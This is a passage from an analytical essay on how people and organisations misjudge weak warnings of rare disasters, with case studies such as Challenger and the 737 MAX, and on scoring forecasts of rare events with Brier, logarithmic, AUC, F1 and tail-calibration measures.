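In *How Not To Predict The Future*, Hickman gives an example from INFER, a forecasting platform used by the US government, where forecasters were asked whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023. Around February, they noticed that the ruling junta had published new election rules and planned to test voting machines. Between 10 February and 6 March, the crowd's forecast rose from 35% to 58%. No further signs of an election appeared, and the forecast gradually fell to roughly 0% by 11 December.

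Raising the forecast from 35% to 58% multiplies the odds by about 2.6. That would have been right if the junta was 2.6 times as likely to take these steps in a year with an election as in a year without one. That ratio seems too high, because a government that only wanted to look as if it was preparing for elections would also publish rules and test machines. Chinmay Ingalagavi, the forecaster who suggested the example, says it is tempting to forget how much of the news an earlier forecast had already allowed for, and to get caught up in everyone else's large revisions. People who get caught up this way treat the crowd's movement as fresh evidence when it mostly reflects news they have already seen.

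The outcome alone doesn't prove that the crowd overreacted. An election also isn't a catastrophe, and an event with a 35% probability isn't rare. The case is useful mainly because it shows how experienced forecasters can overreact to a real but weak signal.

### Rare events that people do not notice

Everyone in these studies was looking at the evidence. Augenblick and colleagues explicitly assume in their theory that people pay attention to signals, and they acknowledge that people may ignore very weak ones. Two other lines of research help explain how rare dangers escape notice.

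In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read about risks with people who learned about them from experience. One choice was between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points. Of the people who read this description, 48% took the gamble. Others pressed buttons to see sample results, as often as they liked, and 20% of them took the gamble. People seemed to give the rare prize more weight when they read about it than when they had to discover it.

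Small samples explain much of the gap. Participants typically drew about 15 times, seven or eight from each option. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble has a 48% chance of never seeing the prize. Those who see it at least once will think it happens at least 14% of the time. The average impression is therefore accurate, but it combines people who think the event never happens with people who think it is more common than it is.

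A meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) confirmed that people give rare events more weight when they read the odds than when they learn from experience. The gap was larger when one option had a certain outcome, and small samples were the main cause but not the only one. This suggests why insiders and outsiders might disagree about a hazardous plant. An engineer with 30 uneventful years can barely tell from direct experience whether the annual risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and may treat both as zero. A neighbour who reads that the risk is 1 in 100,000 may give it too much weight.

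People are also more likely to miss a target when it is rare, even if they are actively searching for it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools among pictures of other objects. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that people miss rare targets in image searches because they press "no" out of habit. In their experiment, the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that it persisted with harder images resembling airport baggage, even when corrections were allowed. Professionals also miss more targets when they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms to the normal workload of a breast cancer screening service, where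 cancers are rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. They missed 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer.

Demanding more evidence before raising an alarm is partly reasonable when targets are rare, because a suspicious shape is less likely to be a cancer when few people have cancer. Searchers do raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, which suggests that they miss more targets largely because they demand more evidence. This becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, because the greater harm should offset some or all of the lower probability. These searchers were also looking for definite objects in a picture, whereas an inspector looking for early signs of an unprecedented failure may not know what those signs look like.

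### Which error to expect

The likely error depends on how the evidence reaches a person:

| Situation | Likely error |
| --- | --- |
| Studying one very weak sign | Too large a change |
| Studying one strong sign with two possible explanations | Too small a change |
| Seeing a vivid incident backed by little data | Too large a change |
| Reading a long record with a slight trend | Too small a change |
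| Seeing a surprising sign with many possible explanations that run from good to bad | Too large a change |
| Judging a danger from one's own uneventful experience | Too little weight on the danger |
| Searching repeatedly and almost never finding anything | More misses |

People can underreact to a warning at first and overreact to it later. Operators who have seen hundreds of harmless readings may overlook the one that matters. If that reading later reaches the public as a striking story with an obvious villain, people may treat it as near-proof of disaster. Telling everyone to take weak signals more seriously would help the operators but make the public's error worse. Organisations also have their own reasons to discount warnings, even when someone inside has judged the evidence correctly.

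None of these experiments tested reactions to a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. The lowest starting probability in the card experiments was 1 in 4. When Augenblick and colleagues allowed for neglect of base rates in their follow-up, one estimate was that people gave the prior log odds 94% of the correct weight. That discount would raise a probability of 25% only to about 26%, but it would raise 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,700 before any signal arrived. A bias that hardly matters in the laboratory could then have as much effect as a genuine weak signal, but nobody knows whether people give prior odds the same weight at such low probabilities.

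Field studies of catastrophes can't easily measure overreaction, because researchers would need to know the correct reaction. They can check a basketball fan's judgments against thousands of past games, but they have no agreed likelihood ratio for a warning about a disaster that has never happened. Two experts can therefore each accuse the other of misreading the same evidence.

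## Why organisations discount warnings

An engineer who judges a warning correctly still has to persuade an organisation to act on it. Colleagues must find time to look at it, managers must believe it, and someone with authority must accept the downsides of acting. The warning can fail at any of these points, sometimes for sensible reasons.

### Rationing attention

Nobody can prepare for everything. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2014), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, model people who plan ahead for normal times and for a rare emergency but can process only a limited amount of information. Attention comes in bits, and each bit devoted to a situation cuts the expected loss from mistakes in that situation to a quarter. With K bits to divide, a planner minimises

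p × L × 4^(−a) + q × M × 4^(−b), where a + b = K

Here p and q are the probabilities of the emergency and of normal times, L and M are the expected losses in each with no preparation, and a and b are the bits given to each. Moving a little attention from one situation to the other shrinks one term and enlarges the other, each in proportion to its size. The total is therefore lowest when the two terms are equal, which means

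remaining loss in the emergency / remaining loss in normal times = q/p

If an emergency is a thousand times less likely than normal conditions, a rational planner will perform a thousand times worse in the emergency. An organisation's good record in normal conditions is therefore a poor guide to how it will cope with a disaster.

Suppose the odds of an emergency are 1 to 1,024, and being unprepared would lead to equal losses in the emergency and in normal times. A planner with seven bits of attention gives one to the emergency and six to normal times, while a planner with five or fewer gives the emergency none. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 4 multiplies the odds by 4, but the first planner gives the emergency only half a bit more, and a planner with four bits still ignores it. An emergency with larger unprepared losses would get more attention, but the ratio between the remaining losses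 in the two situations would stay the same as long as both got some attention.

Quiet periods reduce attention further. In one of Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's examples, the true probability of an emergency is 1% per period, and people start with that estimate but are unsure of it. After 100 periods without an emergency, which happens 36% of the time, their estimate falls to 0.5%. One emergency then doubles the estimate. Although these people follow Bayes' rule throughout, they are least prepared just before the disaster and suddenly become attentive after it.

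None of this is necessarily bad for society. If planners bear the full cost of their mistakes and their decisions don't affect one another, the way they divide their attention also suits everyone else. Their interests diverge from society's under *limited liability*, when a firm or official can lose only so much. Even if the cap is the same in emergencies and ordinary conditions, it matters more in emergencies, because poorly prepared people make their worst mistakes then. As long as the cap is not too low, it therefore weakens the incentive to prepare for emergencies in particular, while society still bears the losses above it. People also prepare less for emergencies when each wants to act as the others do, but this may help or harm society.

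Maćkowiak and Wiederholt apply the model to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut the plant's power. Workers who needed to vent a reactor opened the emergency manual and found no instructions for doing it without electricity. They improvised, but a hydrogen explosion destroyed the reactor building. The danger could have been imagined beforehand. At a safety meeting in June 2009, attended by officials of the plant's owner, someone had brought up an earthquake in 869 that sent a wave more than two miles inland in the same region.

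The published version, *Lack of preparation for rare events* (2018), calls such people "consciously unprepared". That description fits Fukushima, but ordinary negligence would fit too. The model treats preparation purely as thinking, whereas a higher sea wall would have cost money. It explains why the manual had a gap more convincingly than why people who had heard a specific warning did nothing.

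### Lucky escapes

Organisations may discount a near miss, an episode that could have become a catastrophe but did not, even though it should get attention without anyone having to look for it. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students, NASA employees and contractors read about a project manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and in the third a design flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and lower after the failure.

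In a second experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive when a storm might damage its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but told only one group about earlier near misses, and that group took more risks. They argue that near misses make a situation feel less dangerous, even when people have the same statistics.

Surviving a danger can be evidence of safety, so some of this response may be reasonable. Suppose a rover's chance of wheel failure in a storm is either 10% or 40%, with both equally likely at first. One safe drive raises the probability of the lower risk from 50% to 60% and cuts the chance of failure next time from 25% to 22%. Suppose instead that the rover returns with a cracked wheel, which happens on 5% of drives under the lower risk and 20% under the higher one. The probability of the higher risk then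 rises to 80%, and the chance of failure next time rises to 34%. The cracked wheel is therefore evidence of danger, even though the rover returned safely. If the drivers already knew that the risk was 40%, neither drive should change their estimate.

Coin tosses remove the ambiguity because nobody can learn to predict a fair coin. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (2025), participants guessed five tosses, then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. The safest bet paid 25 cents regardless of the results, and the payment doubled for each correct guess required, up to $8 for all five. The bet requiring three correct guesses had the highest average payout, $1. In three experiments, people who had guessed well by luck chose riskier bets, but another experiment with a cruder measure of risk-taking showed no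 effect.

People's response to a near miss also depends on how it looks. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, distinguish escapes that seem to show resilience from those that expose vulnerability. Residents may prepare less for the next hurricane if the last one left their street untouched, but more if it dropped a tree on a neighbour's car. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who had heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves against the next hurricane than those who had heard about a damaging one or none at all, apparently because the escape had made them more optimistic in general.

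Expertise does not seem to stop people from discounting near misses. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, professional risk experts and members of the public both acted less protectively after near misses involving floods or hurricanes. Most of these studies measured responses to written scenarios, however, and the evidence from real storms is less consistent. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes research on people in South Carolina who evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed them. That evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

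### The *Challenger* O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and under the original design gas was never supposed to erode them. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that a ring had come back partly eroded from the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

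Engineers at NASA and at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, investigated and calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal. As more flights returned safely with damaged rings, the engineers came to expect some erosion. In April 1985, a primary ring failed to seal and gas reached the backup. NASA managers then imposed a formal constraint on launches but waived it for every later flight. One argument for flying was that a ring had eroded only a third of the way to failure, which gave a "safety factor" of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that the rings were not meant to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that the design was flawed.

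On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers argued in a teleconference against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. They feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. NASA managers replied that a flight at 75°F had also suffered damage. They were comparing only the damaged flights, whose temperatures showed no clear pattern. The commission included the undamaged flights and found that all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. As with Boettiger and Hastings's collapsed populations, omitting the cases where nothing went wrong had made the evidence misleading.

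Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, where one of them told the vice-president of engineering to think like a manager. The company then reversed its recommendation. Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign. According to Vice's *How mistakes were made*, he was told his concerns were not his responsibility but would be passed on in an advisory capacity, and his boss, Joe Kilminster, signed instead. The top shuttle officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument.

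In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described what had happened as the *normalisation of deviance*, rejecting the popular view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to meet a schedule. Each time the booster's O-rings behaved unexpectedly, the working group analysed the problem, found a reason to consider the risk acceptable and recorded the decision through official channels. It then judged the next anomaly against what it had already accepted instead of against the original design. On the evening before the launch, the engineers who objected lost the argument partly because they were following the same culture's rules, which required numbers, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could say only that the cold was "away from goodness".

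Critics of this account point out that not everyone came to see the deviance as normal. Boisjoly had written to his managers in July 1985 that a failure of the joint could kill people. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan attributed to culture what was due to power, since managers overruled engineers who plainly saw the danger. Vaughan's account explains well how five years of erosion became acceptable, but Perrow's better explains the evening before the launch. Her concept is also hard to use in advance, because engineers go through the same steps when they correctly learn that an anomaly is harmless.

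### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had an agreed numerical estimate of the danger, which nobody had in the *Challenger* case. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft had had the same fault the night before. That crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that was moving the tail surface and finished the flight. Indonesian investigators found that the log entry left out the most important symptoms, so the next crew didn't know about them.

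On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, while Boeing began work on new software. An FAA analysis the following month estimated that, unless MCAS was corrected, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the estimate in December 2019.

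The estimate of fifteen crashes covered thousands of aircraft over several decades, so the risk over a few months was much smaller than the total might suggest. Suppose, in round numbers, that 5,000 aircraft each fly for 30 years. Fifteen crashes is then one per 10,000 aircraft-years. If 350 aircraft fly for five months while Boeing fixes the software, that is about 146 aircraft-years, or a 1.5% chance of a crash. An official could have considered that risk tolerable for a short time.

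The record to that point was much more alarming. The fleet had flown fewer than 300 aircraft-years and had already lost one aircraft to this fault. At a rate of one crash in 300 aircraft-years, the chance of another within five months would be nearly 40%. That estimate is probably too high, because people calculate such a rate only after a crash, and the reminder to pilots should have helped. But to lower it from 40% to 1.5%, one has to be very confident that pilots would recognise the fault and respond in time.

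Boeing had evidence against the usual assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within four seconds. The House committee reported that in 2012 one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated failure and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had not given this result to the FAA, so the regulator estimated the risk without some of the most relevant evidence.

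### Incentives and the burden of proof

Boeing also had a commercial reason to believe that pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training. According to the House committee, Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed that training. Such an incentive can affect judgements without anyone lying, if people check unwelcome results more carefully than convenient ones.

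An individual manager's incentives can be even more lopsided. Suppose the manager and society each lose 1 unit from a delay. In a disaster, the manager loses 50 units because their career ends, while society loses 10,000. Going ahead then benefits the manager on average if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 50, but harms society on average if the chance is above 1 in 10,000. Most of the dangers that weak signals point to fall between those two probabilities, so a selfish manager would ignore them even if well informed.

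Praise and blame after the event make organisations more likely to discount warnings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeated a 1988 experiment in which people judged medical decisions after learning how they had turned out. Participants rated the same decision as worse when the outcome was bad. The effect was 0.77 standard deviations in a version about a patient and 1.1 in one about a physician, both larger than in the original. Even participants who agreed that outcomes should not count showed the effect. A manager who takes a risk and avoids an accident will therefore tend to look competent, while one who cancels a launch can rarely show what would have happened.

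Organisations can also decide in advance how to act on inconclusive evidence by choosing which side must prove its case. Boisjoly testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that on the evening before the Challenger launch the engineers had to prove that it was not. With O-ring damage on seven flights and little data on how the rubber behaved in the cold, they could not have proved either. Two days after the Ethiopian crash, with China and other countries already grounding the MAX, the FAA said it had found no basis for doing the same. It grounded the aircraft the next day, when satellite data showed that the two crashed flights had followed similar paths. The Chinese regulator had much the same evidence at first but, unlike the FAA, did not require a demonstrated link between the crashes.

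In a review of why organisations fail to learn from near misses, Tinsley blames some failures on dysfunctional leadership but thinks more basic psychology also contributes. If so, replacing a bad manager will not be enough as long as the organisation's procedure still makes whoever raises a warning prove a danger that everyone has survived so far.

### What hindsight adds

A weakness of these stories is that they were chosen because the warnings came true. Tinsley, Dillon and their colleague Peter Madsen, quoted in Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019), report that multiple near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied. As with foreshocks, that does not show how often a near miss leads to a disaster.

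*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. Yudkowsky (2008) describes a 1975 experiment in which students read about an unfamiliar conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students were told which of four outcomes had supposedly occurred, and they rated that outcome as more predictable than students who had not been told. An investigator reading Boisjoly's memo after the accident is in the same position as the students who were told the outcome.

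Statistics can provide a partial check on hindsight. In 1989, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used only data from before the accident to estimate the chance that *Challenger*'s O-rings would fail catastrophically. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F (−1°C), compared with about 2% at 60°F. A 13% chance of killing the crew was a very strong reason to wait for warmer weather, and it made launching a bad decision however the flight ended. But at those odds the flight would probably have succeeded, which would have made the engineers look too cautious and given the managers one more safe flight to cite.

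The hindsight objection mainly weakens claims about how often organisations ignore good warnings. It barely affects the near-miss experiments, because the researchers varied the outcome while keeping the decision the same, and it doesn't undermine documents written in advance, such as Boisjoly's memo and the FAA's estimate. Measuring how often organisations ignore good warnings would require a sample of all serious objections, including those that managers overruled without any harm and those that led to pointless delays. An objection from engineers who almost never object may be strong evidence even without numbers to support it, but it means little if they object to every tenth launch.

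### Confidential incident reporting

Aviation has tried to collect warnings before an accident shows which ones mattered. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

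The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove names before sharing reports, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. This lowers the personal risk of giving a warning and lets other airlines learn from it. The system has also produced many alerts about specific hazards, such as confusing charts and runway markings.

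Reports are much less useful for measuring danger, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. A rise may mean that flying has become riskier or that pilots trust the system more. A fall can also be a bad sign. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) describes research by Madsen on two decades of unmanned NASA missions, in which people were less likely to report near misses when the agency's safety climate was poor. Reporting improved when leaders put safety ahead of other goals and stressed the project's importance. People must also recognise a near miss before they can report it, and *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes evidence that pilots, too, judge close calls partly by how they ended.

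Whether confidential reporting prevents accidents is harder to establish. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, and no randomised trial has compared airlines with and without a reporting system. The best related evidence is a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of US airlines between 1990 and 2007, reported in Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015). Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. Collecting more reports of such near misses would therefore not be enough unless someone also worked out how close each one had come to disaster, as nuclear analysts do with precursors.

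Relevant warnings can be hard to distinguish from reports of unrelated problems, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. In November 2018, a few American pilots told the US Aviation Safety Reporting System that their MAX had pitched down shortly after take-off, and another complained that the flight manual was badly inadequate. The pitch-down incidents probably had a different cause from the two MAX crashes, because the pilots said the autopilot was on, and MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in the crashes, worked only with it off. The complaint about the manual did concern a real weakness, since Boeing had left MCAS out of it. After the second crash, newspapers presented both kinds of report as missed warnings.

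## Measuring calibration when almost nothing happens

An organisation could learn whose warnings to trust by asking its engineers for probabilities and comparing them with what happens. Weather services can do this within months because it rains often. But an engineer who forecasts disasters may retire without seeing one, so the organisation would have to judge those forecasts from many years without a disaster.

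### Two scores for a probability

The *Brier score* is the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. (Some researchers, including Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, double the score.) The *logarithmic score* depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

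logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Its logarithmic scores are 2.30 and 0.11.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

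The forecaster can change only the last term, which is zero when p equals q.

Over many forecasts, the average Brier score splits into three parts:

average Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate them, one first groups the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency of events in that group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, f. Both averages are weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), which depends only on how common the events are, so no forecaster can reduce it.

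An earlier example had 10,000 plants, ten of which had serious accidents. These are the scores of the three forecasters in that example, plus one who says accidents are impossible:

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 for every plant | 0 | 0 | 0.000999 | 0.0079 |
| 1% for 600 plants, 1 in 2,350 for the rest | 0 | 0.000005 | 0.000994 | 0.0069 |
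| 40% for the same 600, 5% for the rest | 0.011436 | 0.000005 | 0.012430 | 0.0803 |
| Zero for every plant | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.001000 | Infinite |

The third forecaster's exaggeration shows clearly in the Brier score, but the other three forecasters score almost the same because the uncertainty term makes up nearly all of their scores. Identifying the 600 riskiest plants improves the score by only 0.5%, and calling accidents impossible worsens it by 0.1%.

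### How many quiet questions it takes

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. The forecast is ten times too high, but it worsens the expected Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. On an ordinary question, saying 60% instead of 50% improves the score by 0.09 if the event happens. That is more than the total improvement from saying 0.1% instead of 1% on 900 questions where nothing happens. A tournament that averages Brier scores over both kinds of question will therefore mostly reward skill at the ordinary ones.

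Bayes' rule shows how much evidence is needed to tell the two rare forecasts apart. Each question that passes without an event favours 0.1% over 1% by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. If both forecasts start out equally credible, the number of independent questions needed to favour 0.1% by 20 to 1 is

(0.999/0.99)ⁿ = 20

n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

Separating 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 in the same way takes about 3,300 questions. Luck can also spoil the comparison, because even if 0.1% is right, there is a 28% chance of at least one event in 331 questions. A single event would cut the odds in favour of 0.1% by a factor of ten, and restoring them would take roughly 250 more questions without an event.

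The questions must also be independent. As with signals that share a source, a year without a catastrophe across 331 similar AI systems would provide much less evidence than 331 independent results.

### What the logarithmic score changes

Switching to the logarithmic score does not reduce the number of questions needed below 331. The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, so a 3-point lead corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1.

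The logarithmic score makes errors about small probabilities matter more than the Brier score does. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% raises the expected logarithmic score 85% above the best attainable, compared with 8% for the Brier score. The opposite error, forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1%, adds about twice as many points to the expected logarithmic score, while either error adds the same 0.000081 to the expected Brier score. The disadvantage of the logarithmic score is that a few events dominate the result. In the table, the ten accidents account for about 85% of the second forecaster's logarithmic score.

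Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if it happens, and no later success can make up for it. Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for existential risks partly for this reason, since a forecaster can recover from wrongly calling an event impossible under Brier scoring. Organisers can avoid infinite scores by setting a minimum forecast, but a minimum of 0.1% would hide the difference between a forecaster who believes the probability is one in a thousand and one who believes it is one in a million.

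Some researchers would penalise underestimates of extinction risk more than overestimates, because underestimates could do far more harm. Karger and colleagues object that this would damage forecasters' credibility, and they would rather let the policy-makers who use the forecasts account for the difference in harm. They are right to keep probability and severity separate, because a policy-maker who received exaggerated probabilities and then allowed for the severity of the harm would be counting the severity twice.

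### Scores for alarms

The bee study measured discrimination by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. AUC does not change when events become rarer, provided the scores within each group keep the same distribution. A tool with a good AUC can therefore still produce mostly false alarms. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives approximate figures for a tool that predicts violent offending with an AUC of 0.70. About 70% of its "high-risk" flags are correct when half of the people assessed go on to offend, but only about 10% are correct when 3% go on to offend.

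*Novel decision-theoretic and risk-stratification metrics of predictive performance* (2017) makes a similar point about rare diseases. For a test with a yes-or-no result, the average change in a person's estimated risk is 2f(1 − f) × (2 × AUC − 1), where f is the base rate. With an AUC of 0.95 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the average change is less than 0.2 percentage points.

Other common measures do depend on the base rate. The *F1 score* combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events that trigger one:

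F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + misses)

Suppose an inspector has a million cases and must choose between two rules. The sensitive rule catches 80% of events and raises a false alarm in 1% of other cases. The strict rule catches 10% and raises a false alarm in 1 case in 100,000.

| Base rate | F1, sensitive rule | F1, strict rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
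| 1 in 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.17 |

When the events become rarer, the rule that misses nine events in ten scores best on F1. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, found the same shift in simulations that kept the distributions of risk scores fixed while lowering the base rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. With moderately good scores, the alarm threshold that maximised F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, so almost nothing would trigger an alarm. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which many researchers recommend for rare events, behaved almost identically.

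He proposes a measure that leaves out the base rate:

share of events caught / (α × false alarm rate + 1 − α)

An institution sets α between 0 and 1 according to how much it minds false alarms. When α is 0.5, the sensitive rule scores 1.58 and the strict rule scores 0.20, no matter how rare the events are.

That stability depends on a strong assumption, which Nikolopoulos states openly: the loss from a miss must rise in proportion to the rarity of the event. If it doesn't, rarer events should have a higher threshold. At a base rate of one in a billion, the sensitive rule would raise more than 12 million false alarms for each event it caught, and it would still score better on his measure. His results are a good reason not to use F1 to set an alarm threshold, but a weaker reason to adopt the new measure, because an institution that knows the losses from misses and false alarms can use them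 directly.

Nikolopoulos also reports that AUC approaches 1 as events become rarer. Rarity alone can't cause this, since he drew the scores from the same two distributions at every base rate. The apparent rise may come from samples with as few as 20 events. In a calculation with 200,000 loans, *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) found that multiplying every borrower's odds of default by more than five changed the attainable AUC by only 0.0034.

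### Calibration for extreme events

A forecaster can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for extremes. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, studied this problem in wind speed forecasts that give a probability for every range of speeds. They call forecasts *tail calibrated* above a threshold if winds exceed it as often as the forecasts predicted on average, and if the speeds of those winds are distributed as predicted. For example, half of the winds above the threshold should be faster than the median that the forecasts gave for such winds, and a tenth should be faster than the 90% point.

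Both tests are necessary. A forecaster who thought storms almost never happened could pass the second test by correctly describing how severe they are. When Wessel and colleagues trained a model with a penalty based on the second test alone, its forecasts became much worse by every other measure they used.

Researchers tested three types of model on data from 124 British weather stations, using a threshold of 12.5 metres per second. About 1 in 40 wind speeds exceeded that threshold. None of the models was tail calibrated, and making the model more flexible did not solve the problem. Penalising both kinds of tail error during training improved the forecasts for strong winds, but it made overall calibration and accuracy worse.

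This trade-off arises because the models are imperfect. A model that could represent the true probabilities exactly would be calibrated everywhere, and the penalty wouldn't make its forecasts worse. An imperfect model must make errors somewhere, and ordinary training does little to correct errors about extremes because few cases reveal them. People may have a similar weakness, so a good record on events with probabilities between 10% and 90% doesn't show that someone's 0.1% forecasts are reliable.

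Even testing tail calibration requires a fair number of extreme events. Daily forecasts for 124 stations over the 15-month test period would include about 1,400 winds above a 1 in 40 threshold, but only five or six above a 1 in 10,000 threshold, and several of those could come from the same storm.

### Events that arrive early

Many questions about AI ask whether something will happen by a distant date. Such a question can resolve as "yes" at any time but usually can't resolve as "no" until the deadline. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows that this can make accurate forecasts look too low.

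Suppose there are 1,000 questions about whether various AI milestones will arrive within ten years. Each milestone has a 10% chance of arriving, spread evenly over the decade, and a perfect forecaster says 10% every time. After three years, about 30 milestones have arrived, and the other 970 questions are still open. Someone checking the forecaster's record combines those 30 with 500 older questions that also had forecasts of 10%. All 500 have reached their deadlines, and 50 of them resolved as "yes". In total, 80 of the 530 resolved questions, or 15%, resolved as "yes". The perfect forecaster appears to underestimate, and one who exaggerated by saying 15% every time would appear perfectly calibrated.

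The bias also appears in real data. Lehmann examined 2,018 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, 35 of which had resolved before their scheduled dates and would otherwise still have been open. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. That would matter little for forecasts near 50% but could invalidate a calibration check of forecasts near 1%.

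Researchers can avoid overcounting events that happen early by leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known. Metaculus makes this kind of adjustment in its public track record. The drawback is that researchers may have to wait decades. The US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California in 2008, so nobody can check them fully until 2038. Asking forecasters for a separate probability for each year would let researchers score the years that have passed. Researchers cannot tell from a list of AI milestones already reached whether milestones are arriving sooner than forecasters expected, though they may be.

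Forecasters' incentives create a related problem that filtering the data can't correct. If forecasters care more about their scores now than in ten years, they have a reason to overstate the chance of an early event, because only an early event can improve their scores soon.

### Proxy questions

If the important question won't resolve for decades, forecasters can answer shorter questions related to it. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of early indicators that each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with one another. They also propose a way to choose indicators before any of them resolve. A panel estimates the probability of the final outcome twice, once assuming that the indicator appears and once assuming that it doesn't. The *evidence ratio* is roughly

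evidence ratio = gap between the two average estimates / typical disagreement within the panel

Suppose the panel gives an AI catastrophe a 12% chance if AI systems pass a certain test by 2030 and a 4% chance if they don't, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in each case. The difference between the two forecasts is 8 percentage points, so the ratio of the difference to the standard deviation is 2. If the forecasts depended on who wins a baseball championship instead of the test result, the ratio would be close to zero.

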